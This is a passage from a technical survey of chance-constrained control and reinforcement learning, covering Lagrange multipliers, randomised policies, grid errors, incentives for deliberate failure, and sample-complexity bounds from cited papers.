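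| Price tested, λ | Optimal policy | Cost | Risk | New interval for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Safe both times | 20 | 0 | 0 to 100 |
| 50 | Free, then safe | 8 | 0.2 | 50 to 100 |
| 75 | Safe both times | 20 | 0 | 50 to 75 |
| 62.5 | Safe both times | 20 | 0 | 50 to 62.5 |
| 56.25 | Free, then safe | 8 | 0.2 | 56.25 to 62.5 |

(At λ = 50, taking the free action both times is equally good, but it also breaks the limit.) An even mixture of the last two policies is optimal, with a risk of 0.1 and a cost of 14. The two policies tie at exactly λ = 60.

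An operator may find the coin toss hard to accept. In the one-decision example, the controller takes a 20% risk in half of all runs and none in the others, so the overall risk is 10% only before the coin is tossed. Schmid and colleagues consider the formulation suitable for tasks that restart from the same state many times, where the average over runs matters. For a mission that happens once, a designer might prefer the safer of the two policies, even though it performs worse.

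### The claim that a deterministic policy is enough

Cordiano and colleagues claim that their algorithm for infinite horizons converges to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and feasible. They adjust the price gradually instead of bisecting. If r(k) is the risk of the policy that is optimal at the current price λ(k), the next price is

λ(k+1) = max( 0, λ(k) + a(k) · (r(k) − δ) )

The step sizes a(k) shrink towards zero, but slowly enough for their sum to be infinite. The Lagrange multiplier rises when the policy is too risky and falls when the policy is safer than the constraint requires.

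The analysis assumes continuous dynamics, continuous and bounded costs, and compact sets of safe states and actions. The disturbance must have zero probability of putting the next state exactly on the boundary of the safe set. Strong duality also requires Slater's condition, which in its usual form means that some policy satisfies the constraint with some margin. Cordiano and colleagues acknowledge that several policies may be optimal at the final Lagrange multiplier and that some of them may violate the constraint, but they offer a proof that the policy from their algorithm does not.

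The one-decision example meets these conditions. Its two actions form a compact set, the safe action's risk is strictly below the limit, and the horizon is infinite if the system rests at no cost after the decision. Yet the best feasible deterministic policy costs 10 and the optimum is 5, so no deterministic policy is both feasible and optimal. When the price is below 50, the algorithm returns the free action, with a risk of 0.2, and raises the price. When the price is above 50, it returns the safe action, with a risk of 0, and lowers the price. The price converges to 50, but the risk keeps switching between 0.2 and 0.

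The proof correctly shows that the average risk over the iterations, weighted by the step sizes, does not exceed δ in the limit. In the example this average tends to 0.1. Cordiano and colleagues then use the Stolz–Cesàro theorem to get from the average to the final policy, but the theorem requires the successive risks to converge, and here they do not.

The claim therefore also requires the risks to converge to the risk of the final policy. They do if the optimal policy at the final Lagrange multiplier is unique, which Schmid and colleagues show is true when the lower edge of the plot has no straight segments. A system with finitely many states and actions over a finite horizon has finitely many deterministic policies, so its lower edge consists entirely of straight segments, and mixing is necessary for all but a few values of δ. Continuous actions often round off the corners, but a choice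 between two separate routes around an obstacle can still leave a straight segment.

### Linear programming instead of bisection

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, replace the search for λ with a single optimisation. For a fixed λ, the recursion sets J to the minimum over all actions. A function that is no larger than the right-hand side for any action therefore lies at or below the true J. The designer can write this as a list of inequalities and make J(0, x(0), ξ(0)) as large as possible:

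J(N, x, ξ) ≤ q(x) + λ · (1 − ξ − δ)

J(t, x, ξ) ≤ c(x, u) + E[ J(t+1, x′, ξ′) ] for every action u

The problem is linear in both the values J and the multiplier λ, so a single linear program can optimize them together, and the λ in its solution is the optimal multiplier. For the one-decision example, the inequalities reduce to J ≤ 10 − 0.1λ and J ≤ 0.1λ. The largest J that satisfies both is 5, at λ = 50.

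This program determines the value only at the starting state. At other states its values may be too low, which could lead a controller to choose the wrong actions. A second linear program therefore keeps λ at its optimum and maximises a weighted sum of the values at all states, raising each to its true level. The designer then knows which actions tie at each state. Using only these actions, one recursion finds the lowest-cost policy and another finds the safest. The controller mixes the two policies as before, and the result has no bisection error.

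The method also covers tasks in which the system has to reach a target, or reach it without leaving the safe set. For tasks that combine both requirements, the flag takes three values: still under way, failed and arrived. Schmid and colleagues tested all three kinds of task on a simulated vehicle in a 10-by-10 square, with random disturbances to its position and heading and a cost equal to its total speed over 15 steps. Computing the solution took about one minute for the tasks with a two-valued flag and about two minutes for the task with a three-valued flag.

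The benefit of mixing depended on the task. When the vehicle had to stay in the safe set with 90% probability, the two tied policies had success rates of 89.98% and 90.01%, so the choice between them did not matter. When it had to reach a target with 60% probability, the lower-cost policy succeeded in 52.77% of runs at a cost of 10.69, and the safer one in 68.75% at a cost of 14.82. Mixing them gave a success rate of exactly 60% at a cost of 12.56. Using only the safer policy would have raised the cost by 18%.

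In the first task, the last few percentage points of safety also raised the cost sharply. The safest policy stayed in the safe set with 96.44% probability and had a cost of 11.43. Accepting a probability of 90% reduced the cost to 2.17.

### What a grid costs

All these success rates refer to a simplified system. The vehicle's position is continuous, and a computer can store J for only finitely many states. Schmid and colleagues divided the square into 11 × 11 cells and treated every position in a cell as if it were one representative point. They then applied the policies to the continuous system in 10,000 simulated runs:

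| Task | Success rate on the grid | Success rate on the continuous system |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the safe set | 90.00% | 86.02% |
| Reach the target | 60.00% | 57.12% |
| Reach the target safely | 35.00% | 30.80% |

In the first task, a loss of four points means violations are 40% more frequent than the designer allowed. Some of the loss may come from the transition probabilities, which Schmid and colleagues estimated from 400 samples each.

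A bound on this loss comes from Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. Let Δ be the largest distance between two points in the same cell and |S| the volume of the safe set. Let h be the largest rate at which the probability density of any next state changes as the current state moves. Moving the current state within its cell changes the density at each point by at most h·Δ. Summed over the safe set, this changes the probability of success by at most h·|S|·Δ per step, so on a regular grid

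loss of safety ≤ N · h · |S| · Δ

To keep the risk on the real system at most δ, a designer can solve the problem on the grid with δ reduced by this bound. The bound is proportional to Δ, so a fine enough grid makes the loss as small as desired.

The required grid can be impractically fine. The 2026 experiments have 15 steps, a square of area 100, cells with sides of 0.2 and position noise with a variance of 0.025. These values give h ≈ 24 and Δ ≈ 0.28, so if most of the square is safe, the bound is in the thousands. A probability cannot fall by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in these experiments. Lowering it to 0.05 would require cells about 200,000 times narrower in each direction. The bound is so loose because it uses the density's steepest slope everywhere in the safe set, although a Gaussian density is almost zero a few standard deviations from its mean.

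The simple tank has the same problem even with only one variable. If its inflows were independent, the next level would have a standard deviation of 0.005, and h would be about 9,700. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 over 16 steps would take nearly four million cells for the level alone. A designer would more likely choose a moderate grid, simulate the resulting policy on the continuous system, and solve again with a smaller δ if the risk is too high.

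The number of variables limits the method more than the width of the cells does. With 100 cells per variable, the grid needs 100 cells for the tank's level alone, 10,000 with the latest inflow added, and a million with the concentration in the tank as well. Recording the two inflow streams separately raises this to 100 million, which still leaves out the hidden shift in the incoming concentrations. Schmid and colleagues suggest approximating J by a weighted sum of a few chosen functions, which avoids the grid but adds an approximation error of its own. Their first paper acknowledges that convex methods are much faster where the problem allows them.

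### Why an optimal policy may fail on purpose

An exact solution can behave in ways the designer did not intend. The 2026 paper by Schmid and colleagues gives a single-step example with two actions. The first has zero cost and always leads to an unsafe state. The second has a cost of 1 and leads to a safe state half of the time. The required probability of safety is 25%, so δ = 0.75. The unique optimum is to choose each action with probability one half, which gives an expected cost of 0.5 and exactly 25% safety. The controller therefore takes the action that is certain to fail in half of all runs, because that action has zero cost. Always choosing the second action would keep the system safe in 50% of runs, but the expected cost would be 1.

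The mixing argument also explains why this happens in larger problems. If giving up has a low cost, the plot of risk and cost contains a point with a risk of 1 and a cost near 0. The line from that point to a careful policy may lie below every policy that takes moderate risks. The optimal controller then mixes careful runs with runs in which it gives up, and it uses the designer's risk allowance on the latter.

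Schmid and colleagues found related behaviour in their first paper when they compared their method with an earlier one by Ono and colleagues. The earlier method uses Boole's inequality and applies the penalty λ at every violating step instead of once per run. In a simulated fishery, the controller had to maximise the catch over 100 steps while keeping the stock above 13 units with a probability of at least 75%. Below that level the stock almost never recovered. The policy with a single penalty fished more heavily early on and, if the stock was in serious danger, took whatever was left. It caught 130.13 units on average. The policy with a penalty per step protected the stock until so few steps remained that few penalties could accumulate, then fished it to collapse, for a catch of 121.69.

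A penalty λ for each unsafe step therefore doesn't prevent deliberate failure, and it can also favour the riskier policy. Schmid and colleagues describe a three-step case in which two policies have the same operating cost, but one fails at the first step with probability 0.1 and the other fails at the last step with probability 0.2. A run that fails at the first step remains unsafe for all three steps, so the expected penalties are 0.3λ and 0.2λ. The second policy has the lower expected penalty for every positive λ, although it is twice as likely to fail.

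### Counting only the cost of safe runs

Whether deliberate failure is acceptable depends on what a failed run means. In a building that is 26 °C instead of 23 °C on a summer day, the violation is reversible and the energy saved is a real saving. An airline that minimises fuel has no use for the fuel saved by a crash. For problems of the second type, Schmid and colleagues propose to minimise the cost of safe runs only. They give each run a weight a between 0 and 1, which the optimiser chooses together with the policy:

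minimise over π and a: E[ a · total cost ]

subject to: E[ a · 1{all states safe} ] ≥ 1 − δ

An unsafe run adds cost without helping to satisfy the constraint, so its optimal weight is 0. Fixing the weights at 1 for every safe run and 0 for every unsafe one would let the controller remove a run's accumulated cost from the objective by crashing. Suppose λ is 18 and a vehicle has already used 25 units of energy. Finishing safely would add at least 25 to the objective and subtract only 18, while crashing would add nothing, so the controller would do better to steer into an obstacle.

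With free weights, the optimiser drops any safe run whose cost exceeds λ. Such a run then counts towards neither the cost nor the required safety, whether it ends well or badly, so crashing saves nothing. (In one derivation the weight also multiplies the required safety level, which gives a cut-off of λδ. The problem as stated above, and the version that the algorithm solves, give λ.)

In the one-step example, the controller can now always take the action that costs 1 and give half weight to the runs that succeed. The counted cost is 0.25, the counted safety is the required 25%, and the actual safety is 50%. However, the old policy, which gives up in half of all runs, has the same counted cost and safety. Schmid and colleagues add a second optimisation to select the safest of the tied policies. As written, it maximises the counted safety, which is 25% for both policies. To separate them,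 it would have to maximise the probability that a run is safe, whether or not the run counts. Schmid and colleagues found no measurable ambiguity of this kind in their larger experiments.

The revised problem is again a CMDP, but its state must include the cost accumulated so far, because the weight of a run depends on its total cost. This adds a continuous variable to the grid. In the experiments, 50 × 50 positions and 225 cost levels gave 562,500 states, and solving for one value of λ took 80 to 110 seconds.

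In these experiments, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target within 15 steps without touching an obstacle, using as little total speed as possible. A run that did not reach the target counted as unsafe. Schmid and colleagues computed policies for four environments with a required success rate of 60% and simulated each 1,000 times:

| Environment | Safe runs, standard | Safe runs, revised | Unsafe runs, standard | Unsafe runs, revised | All runs, standard | All runs, revised |
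|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 9.84 | 12.53 |
| Simple-Slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 8.47 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 5.85 | 5.93 |

Under the standard formulation, unsafe runs had an average cost below 1 because the vehicle hardly left its starting point. The other runs took a cautious route. Under the revised formulation, the vehicle nearly always set out, and it failed only when a risky shortcut went wrong. This lowered the cost of safe runs by 24% in Balls, where the vehicle has to pass between round obstacles, and by 12% in Simple-Slit, where a narrow gap offers a shortcut. In Simple the difference was only 1%, which could be chance, especially since Schmid and colleagues adjusted λ by a heuristic search until the success rate was about 60%. Over all runs, the standard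 policies had a lower average cost in every environment, as expected, because they minimise that average.

The controller has an unusually strong incentive to fail in these tasks, because standing still incurs no cost and counts as a failure. In the environment with the gap, this incentive was so strong that allowing more risk under the standard formulation only increased the number of runs in which the vehicle stayed at the start, without lowering the cost of safe runs. Under the revised formulation, allowing more risk let the vehicle take the shorter route through the gap. Raising λ from 14 to 20 made it take the longer route around instead, which increased the success rate from 46% to 96% and the average cost of a safe run from 12.41 to 16.99.

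### Learners whose episodes end at the first violation

The same incentive can arise in reinforcement learning when a training episode ends at the first violation and no further costs follow. Let C be the expected operating cost of the rest of the episode if the learner carries on, and r the probability that it will violate the limits anyway. Carrying on costs C + λr, and failing immediately costs λ. A learner that can fail at will therefore prefers to do so whenever

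C > λ · (1 − r)

With λ = 50 and a remaining cost of 10, this happens once the risk of continuing exceeds 80%, but if there is no penalty for violations, it happens whenever the remaining cost is positive.

More training does not remove this behaviour, because the optimal policy itself includes the violation and a better learner finds that policy more reliably. Schmid and colleagues distinguish this from the behaviour of a short-sighted learner, which harms its own long-term performance only until it has learned the optimal policy.

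In a run of fixed length, adding the same constant to the cost of every step does not change which policy is optimal. If violations end the run, a positive constant makes failure more attractive, while a negative one, such as a reward for every step completed, makes it less attractive.

Geibel and Wysotzki end the tank's run at the first violation, but this creates little incentive to violate the constraint deliberately. The published open-loop cost falls from 0.0484 to 0.0123 when δ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, an average reduction of about 0.36 per unit of probability. Even if ending the run saved the entire 0.0484, a deliberate overflow would be worthwhile only if the risk of a violation from continuing were above 87%. Where the remaining costs are larger, the designer can let the episode continue after a violation, or end it and add the highest cost that the remaining steps could have incurred.

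## Learning the policy from samples when the dynamics are unknown

Dynamic programming averages over the possible next states, so it needs their probabilities. A learner without these probabilities can estimate each average from transitions observed in a simulator or the real system. Some learning methods keep an average cost within a budget, and others limit the probability of violating a constraint. All of them have to observe violations to learn from them, so training usually takes place in simulation.

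### Two Q-functions and one weight

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates a number Q(x, u) for every state and action: the total cost to expect if the controller takes action u in state x and the best actions afterwards. Geibel and Wysotzki estimate two such numbers. Q_C(x, u) is the expected operating cost, and Q_R(x, u) is the probability that the run will violate its limits. The learner prefers the action with the lowest weighted sum

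Q_R(x, u) + v · Q_C(x, u)

The weight v is the reciprocal of the Lagrange multiplier, v = 1/λ.

Suppose the learner takes action u in state x, pays the operating cost c and arrives in state x′. The charge d is 1 if the run has just violated its limits and 0 otherwise. If u* is the preferred action in x′, the learner updates both estimates:

Q_C(x, u) ← (1 − a) · Q_C(x, u) + a · ( c + γ · Q_C(x′, u*) )

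Q_R(x, u) ← (1 − a) · Q_R(x, u) + a · ( d + Q_R(x′, u*) )

The learning rate a determines how much a single observation changes the risk estimate. For example, if a is 0.05 and the current estimate is 0.10, a step that ends in a violation raises the estimate to 0.145, while a step to a state whose preferred action has an estimated risk of 0.08 lowers it to 0.099. Neither formula contains a transition probability. Likely next states occur more often in the samples, so they have more influence on the estimates.

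Training starts with v = 0, so the learner minimises risk alone. If the resulting risk is above δ, the learner has found no policy that satisfies the constraint. Otherwise it raises v in small steps and continues learning after each one, starting from the previous estimates. It stops when the risk exceeds δ and keeps the last policy that satisfied the constraint. In the one-decision example of the previous section, where the safe action costs 10 and the free one fails with probability 0.2, the learner's preference switches from the safe action to the free one at v = 0.02. With δ = 0.1, it keeps the safe action at a cost of 10, although a randomised policy would satisfy the constraint at a cost of 5. Geibel and Wysotzki accept the higher cost because they want a predictable controller. They suggest that state-dependent weights might lead to better policies.

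For a fixed weight and finitely many states, the estimates converge to those of an optimal policy if both costs have the same discount factor. With an undiscounted risk, the operating cost must therefore be undiscounted too. Every run must also end, or at least one policy must end every run and any policy that fails to do so must have infinite cost. The tank's 16-step runs meet these conditions. If only the operating cost is discounted, the estimates may oscillate, because a policy that depends only on the state cannot account for elapsed time. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with a discounted risk and using a separate, undiscounted risk estimate to decide when to stop.

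Geibel and Wysotzki tested their method on a 6 × 6 grid. The left and bottom edges were error states. One goal was next to these edges and the other was in the opposite corner. A move went in the wrong direction with probability 0.21, and reaching a goal earned a reward of 1, discounted with γ = 0.9. The risk had to stay below 0.13 from every starting cell. The safest policy met this limit and earned 0.442 on average. Ignoring risk raised the average to 0.46 but exceeded the limit from two cells. The algorithm stopped at v = 0.64 with a policy between these two that met the limit from every cell. Convergence was not guaranteed, since only the reward was discounted. Geibel and Wysotzki attribute the stable result to the learning rate, which shrank to zero.

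### Adjusting the policy and the multiplier together

Policy-gradient methods describe the policy by a list of parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network that converts the state into a distribution over actions. Let C(θ) be the expected operating cost and r(θ) the violation probability. Each iteration changes both the policy and the Lagrange multiplier a little:

θ ← θ − a · ( ∇C(θ) + λ · ∇r(θ) )

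λ ← max( 0, λ + b · ( r(θ) − δ ) )

Here a and b are step sizes. The scheme is called primal-dual because θ is the variable of the original (primal) problem and λ is the variable of its dual. Cordiano and colleagues adjust λ by the same rule but compute an optimal policy for each value of λ, whereas this scheme changes the policy by only one small step.

The learner can estimate r(θ) by simulating runs and counting violations. The gradient is harder, because a change in θ changes which runs occur. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, derive it from the probability of a single run:

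P_θ(run) = P(x(0)) · Πₜ π_θ(u(t) | x(t)) · P(x(t+1) | x(t), u(t))

Only the policy's factors depend on θ. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which the transition terms have zero gradient, so

∇P_θ(run) = P_θ(run) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(u(t) | x(t))

Whether a given run violates the limits does not depend on θ. Adding up this equation over all runs that do gives

∇r(θ) = E[ 1{violation} · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(u(t) | x(t)) ]

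The unknown transition probabilities no longer appear, so the learner can estimate the expectation from simulated runs. Each term ∇ log π_θ points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, so moving θ in the opposite direction for runs that violate the constraint makes the actions in those runs less likely.

The signal is sparse because safe runs contribute nothing to this average. A learner needs about 900 runs to estimate a violation probability of 0.1 with a relative standard error of 10%, and about 100,000 runs for a probability of 0.001. The gradient estimate is usually noisier than the probability estimate. The signal also doesn't show which actions caused a violation. If the tank's level falls too low at step 14, all the earlier outflows receive equal blame, even those that kept the level up. A learned risk function such as Q_R can reduce this noise by estimating how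 much each action changes the risk.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

The one-decision example is simple enough to follow the updates exactly. Let p be the probability that the controller takes the free action. The expected cost is 10·(1 − p) and the risk is 0.2p, so for δ = 0.1 the updates are

p ← p + a · ( 10 − 0.2λ )

λ ← λ + b · ( 0.2p − 0.1 )

The balance point is p = 0.5 and λ = 50. Suppose p is above 0.5 and λ is below 50. The risk is too high, so λ rises, but p starts to fall only once λ passes 50. λ is at its highest when p gets back to 0.5, so p keeps falling. The policy is now safer than necessary and λ falls too, but p rises again only once λ drops below 50. Then the cycle repeats. With very small steps, p and λ circle the balance point indefinitely. The risk averaged over a full cycle is 0.1, but the final policy's risk may be well above or below that.

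Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, explain this behaviour in terms of control engineering. They treat training itself as a system to control, with λ as the input and the measured safety as the output. The Lagrangian method adds up all past errors r − δ, as an integral controller does, and such controllers tend to overshoot. The older penalty method sets λ in proportion to the current error:

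λ = K_P · max( 0, r(θ) − δ )

A proportional controller produces output only while an error remains. In the example, λ must be 50 at the balance point, so the risk settles at 0.1 + 50/K_P, which is 0.15 for K_P = 1,000 and 0.105 for K_P = 10,000. But a large K_P limits the policy step size a. With K_P = 10,000, any a above 0.005 makes each correction larger than the error it corrects, and the oscillations grow.

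Peng and colleagues combine the two:

λ = max( 0, K_P · (r − δ) + K_I · I )

where I is the accumulated error. The integral term removes the remaining error, and the proportional term damps the cycle. They also divide each policy step by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't produce a large step.

A small δ also makes the accumulated error I slow to shrink. Suppose δ is 0.001 and the initial policy fails in half of all runs. The accumulated error then grows by 0.499 per iteration, but it can shrink by at most 0.001 per iteration because the violation probability cannot fall below zero. Undoing a single early iteration therefore takes 499 iterations with no violations, during which the policy is far too cautious. Peng and colleagues therefore use what control engineers call integral separation. They stop adding to I while the violation probability exceeds δ by more than 0.2, and add only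 30% of the error while the excess is between 0.05 and 0.2.

### Methods that limit an expected cost

The more common limit on expected total cost gives a less sparse signal because every step with a cost contributes to the gradient. Paternain and colleagues (2019), cited by Peng and colleagues, replaced the joint constraint with a stricter one, a sum over time steps, and solved the resulting problem with a Lagrangian method. An earlier algorithm by Peng's group used the sum only to choose the direction of each update and checked the policy against the original probability.

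Joshua Achiam and colleagues published constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017. Each CPO update looks for the best policy that satisfies the estimated cost limit and stays close to the current policy. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, apply CPO to the expected discounted number of violating steps. If β is the budget in the update, the new policy's expected number is at most

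β + √(2s) · γ · η / (1 − γ)²

Here s limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, and η is the highest expected risk at the next step from any state. With s = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the second term is about 140. The discounted number of violating steps cannot exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing for these values. It becomes useful only for much smaller steps or very low risks.

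Shen and colleagues want a joint guarantee that, from any safe state, the next T steps are all safe with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove that limiting the expected discounted number of violating steps to δ gives this guarantee if the discount factor γ is large enough and T is small enough, but the proof doesn't give values for either. Any violation within T steps adds at least γᵀ to the discounted number, so limiting the expected number to δ·γᵀ keeps the joint risk at or below δ. For δ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and T = 16, the limit is 0.085.

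They also bound the effect of estimating the constraint from N sampled transitions. If the update uses a limit that is lower by a margin m, the new policy is feasible with probability at least

1 − exp( −2N · m² · (1 − γ)² )

again provided that γ is large enough, T small enough and the policy steps suitably small. With m = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, a probability of 95% requires about six million transitions for a single update.

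Shen and colleagues study policies that choose between two actions by a biased coin toss. They prove that some policy of this kind is optimal under their joint constraint, with actions and coin probabilities that may depend on the state. Their training procedure is simpler and starts by training several ordinary policies under different limits. It then estimates the performance and constraint value of each and uses a linear program to find the best mixture, which needs at most two of them. When the base algorithm is CPO, the mixture limits an expected cost, although the theory is about limiting a probability.

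In one numerical example, a point had to pass dangerous regions on its way to a target. With the violation probability limited to 17%, the mean reward was 1.83 for a randomized policy and 0.87 for a deterministic policy, which always took a detour. The randomized policy lost its advantage once the limit reached about 22%, because the deterministic policy could then take the direct route too.

The linear program averages the results of complete runs, so its figures are correct if the controller draws one policy at the start of each run and keeps it. The published algorithm instead draws a new policy at every step. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, switching between them at random could lead into the obstacle.

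### Limiting a percentile

Chow and colleagues limit the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of a run's total constraint cost Z, which is the average of Z over the worst fraction δ of runs. They add the auxiliary variable ν from the CVaR formula to the primal-dual scheme and look for a saddle point of

L = C(θ) + λ · ( ν + (1/δ) · E[ max(Z − ν, 0) ] − β )

The algorithm simulates a batch of runs, moves θ and ν in the direction that reduces L, and moves λ in the direction that increases it. The derivative with respect to ν is

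λ · ( 1 − P(Z ≥ ν)/δ )

If δ is 0.05 and 8% of runs cost at least ν, this derivative is −0.6λ and ν rises. It settles where about 5% of runs exceed it, which is the value-at-risk. By the same argument as for the violation probability, the policy gradient of the CVaR term is

(λ/δ) · E[ max(Z − ν, 0) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(u(t) | x(t)) ]

Only runs whose cost exceeds ν contribute to the signal, about five in a batch of 100 for δ = 0.05. Unlike a violation indicator, the signal also depends on how far the cost exceeds ν, so it distinguishes a slight excess from a disastrous one.

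Chow and colleagues also give actor-critic versions, which update the policy at every step instead of waiting for complete runs. These versions need a state that includes the constraint cost accumulated so far. The paper adapts both kinds of algorithm to the chance constraint P(Z ≥ β) ≤ δ. The methods estimate gradients from sampled experience, without a model.

Convergence to locally optimal policies has been proved for finite state and action sets. The proof assumes that run lengths have a fixed upper bound, that the action probabilities change smoothly with the policy parameters θ, and that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. The result holds in the limit of infinitely many updates, so a designer can't use it to decide how many runs to simulate. A locally optimal policy may also be far from the best one. If two routes lead around an obstacle, small changes to a policy that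 takes the longer route need not lead to the shorter one.

### Limiting the violation probability itself

Peng and colleagues use the violation probability directly in both the multiplier and the policy update, but their algorithm needs a differentiable model of the dynamics. It simulates each run from the equations x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)) and uses the chain rule to calculate how every later state changes with θ. The methods of Geibel and Wysotzki and of Chow and colleagues need only sampled transitions or runs, which may come from a simulator whose equations are not accessible.

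For a fixed sequence of disturbances, a tiny change in the policy almost never turns a safe run into an unsafe one. The derivative of the violation indicator is therefore zero nearly everywhere. Peng and colleagues replace the safety indicator with a smooth function of z, the distance inside the limit:

φ(z) = (1 + b₁τ) / ( 1 + b₂τ · exp(−z/τ) )

For small τ, φ is close to 1 inside the limit and close to 0 outside. The expected product of φ over all time steps approximates the probability of a safe run, and under mild conditions its gradient approaches the gradient of the true probability as τ shrinks. The smooth approximation is used only for the gradient, while the multiplier still uses the fraction of sampled runs that were unsafe.

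Their test problem is a car that should follow another closely while keeping a gap of more than 2 metres over 40 steps. They set τ = 0.001, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.45, which makes φ about 0.94 at 5 millimetres beyond the limit and 0.01 at 12 millimetres. The gradient therefore comes mainly from runs whose smallest gap lies in this narrow range, and the signal is still sparse. With a larger τ, more runs would contribute to the gradient, but φ would approximate the probability less accurately.

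Each iteration simulated 4,096 runs. Penalty methods with K_P = 12 and K_P = 80 both failed to reach the required safety, and the higher value also caused oscillations. The purely integral method roughly satisfied the constraint but oscillated at a required safety of 90%. The combined method met both requirements, 90% and 99.9%, and earned more than the integral method. It reached 99.9% after about 250 iterations, at least five times faster than a version that estimated the gradient without the model. (Peng and colleagues cite Geibel and Wysotzki as an example of the penalty method, but their comparison does not test the 2005 algorithm, which uses Q-learning and raises its weight step by step.)

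If a policy just meets a required safety of 99.9%, a batch of 4,096 runs contains about four violations on average, with a standard deviation of about two. The multiplier is therefore adjusted using a very noisy estimate. The method also depends on its settings more than the average safety shows. At the 90% requirement, raising K_P from 15 to 60 lowered the average safety over five training runs from 90.0% to 88.2%, but increased the reported spread from 1.8 to 6.6 percentage points. A designer who trains only one policy could therefore get one whose safety is well below 90%.

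Two other approaches avoid a continuously changing multiplier. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2020) treat safety and reward as two objectives and use lexicographic learning, which ranks objectives instead of adding them. A designer can also tighten the limits by a margin, called the back-off, train a policy against them, measure its risk and adjust the back-off until the risk is close to δ. For the tank, this could mean training with an upper limit of 0.72 and raising it if hardly any run exceeds 0.75. This method needs no Gaussian formula because the measured risk determines the back-off, but every change in the back-off requires more training.

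### How many samples a finite problem needs

Convergence proofs for policy gradients usually say nothing definite about a policy after a finite amount of training. Lu and Yi give finite-sample guarantees for problems with finitely many states and actions. Their constraint limits a discounted total cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1:

P( Σₜ γᵗ d(x(t), u(t)) > β ) ≤ δ

A joint constraint over N steps fits this form if we count only the first violation. A first violation at step τ adds γ^τ, so it exceeds a budget β between γᴺ⁺¹ and γᴺ exactly when τ is at most N.

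They call their method a Bellman distributional certificate. It begins by adding the remaining budget to the state, rounded to a grid. Every cost is rounded up and the initial budget down, with a small allowance for costs after a finite horizon H, so any run that breaks the real constraint also breaks the rounded one. The learner then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw n next states for every combination of state and action, and record their frequencies.
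2. For each combination, collect all next-state distributions whose KL divergence from these frequencies is below a threshold.
3. For any policy, calculate the violation probability backwards from step H, always using the worst distribution in the set.
4. Among the policies whose calculated risk is below δ by a sufficient margin, choose the one with the best estimated return, or return no policy if there is none.

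Step 3 uses the recursion

q(x, b, t) = max over p: Σ p(x′) · q(x′, b′, t+1)

where b is the remaining budget, b′ is its value after the current cost, and p ranges over the set for the current state and action.

The sets guard against choosing a policy whose risk was underestimated by chance. With 10 actions and 1,000 states, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies even if the action depends only on the state. If a learner estimated each policy's risk from its own simulated runs, some unsafe policies would look safe, and the search for high returns might select one of them. Lu and Yi instead need only the 10,000 sets to contain the true distributions. If they do, the calculated risk is an upper bound on the true risk of every policy, including the one chosen after looking at the data.

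The guarantee uses two tolerances: ε for the return and a safety margin ρ. With high probability, the chosen policy satisfies the original constraint, and its return is within ε of the best policy whose rounded risk is at most δ − ρ. (If the planner is not exact, its error adds to ε.) For n_x states, n_u actions and at most K possible next states per combination, the total number of samples, apart from constants and logarithms, is

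K · n_x · n_u · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

The ε term is the usual number of samples needed to estimate returns, and the ρ term is the number needed to certify safety near the limit. Lu and Yi prove that, for fixed K, no learner can succeed with fewer samples in the worst case, again apart from constants and logarithms. In their hardest example for safety, each state has one safe action, and the others raise the failure probability per step by an amount proportional to ρ(1 − γ). Detecting such a small difference in a rare event takes about 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) samples for each action.

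The comparison is with Yi, Lu and Wu (2025), *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, who estimated the violation probability of each policy separately. In the notation of the 2026 paper, their bound is

n_x² · n_u · (1 − γ)⁻⁴ · ( 1/ε² + 1/ρ² )

For 1,000 states, γ = 0.99 and fixed K, the new return term is smaller by a factor of about 10⁵ and the new safety term by about 10⁹. Part of this gain depends on K. If every state can follow every other, K equals the number of states, n_x, and the new bound also grows with n_x².

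The required number of samples is still large. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, K = 2, γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the inequalities in the proof require about 580 million samples per state-action pair for the safety part alone. The proof covers the worst case, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

The method assumes that the costs and rewards are known and that the learner can sample a next state from any state and action on demand, which normally requires a simulator. The learner must also know K. If K has to be much smaller than the number of grid cells, the method does not apply to a tank whose level is rounded to a grid, because a Gaussian inflow gives every cell a positive probability. Cutting off extreme inflows would fix this. The analysis covers only deterministic policies.

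The largest assumption is that a planner can carry out step 4. Lu and Yi show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with known dynamics and no randomness. In their proof, the controller passes a row of items and takes or leaves each one. Taking an item adds its value to the reward and its weight to the constrained total, scaled to cancel the discounting. Because nothing is random, the violation probability is 0 or 1, and finding the best policy means solving the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A learner may therefore have enough data to identify a good policy but no fast way to compute it.

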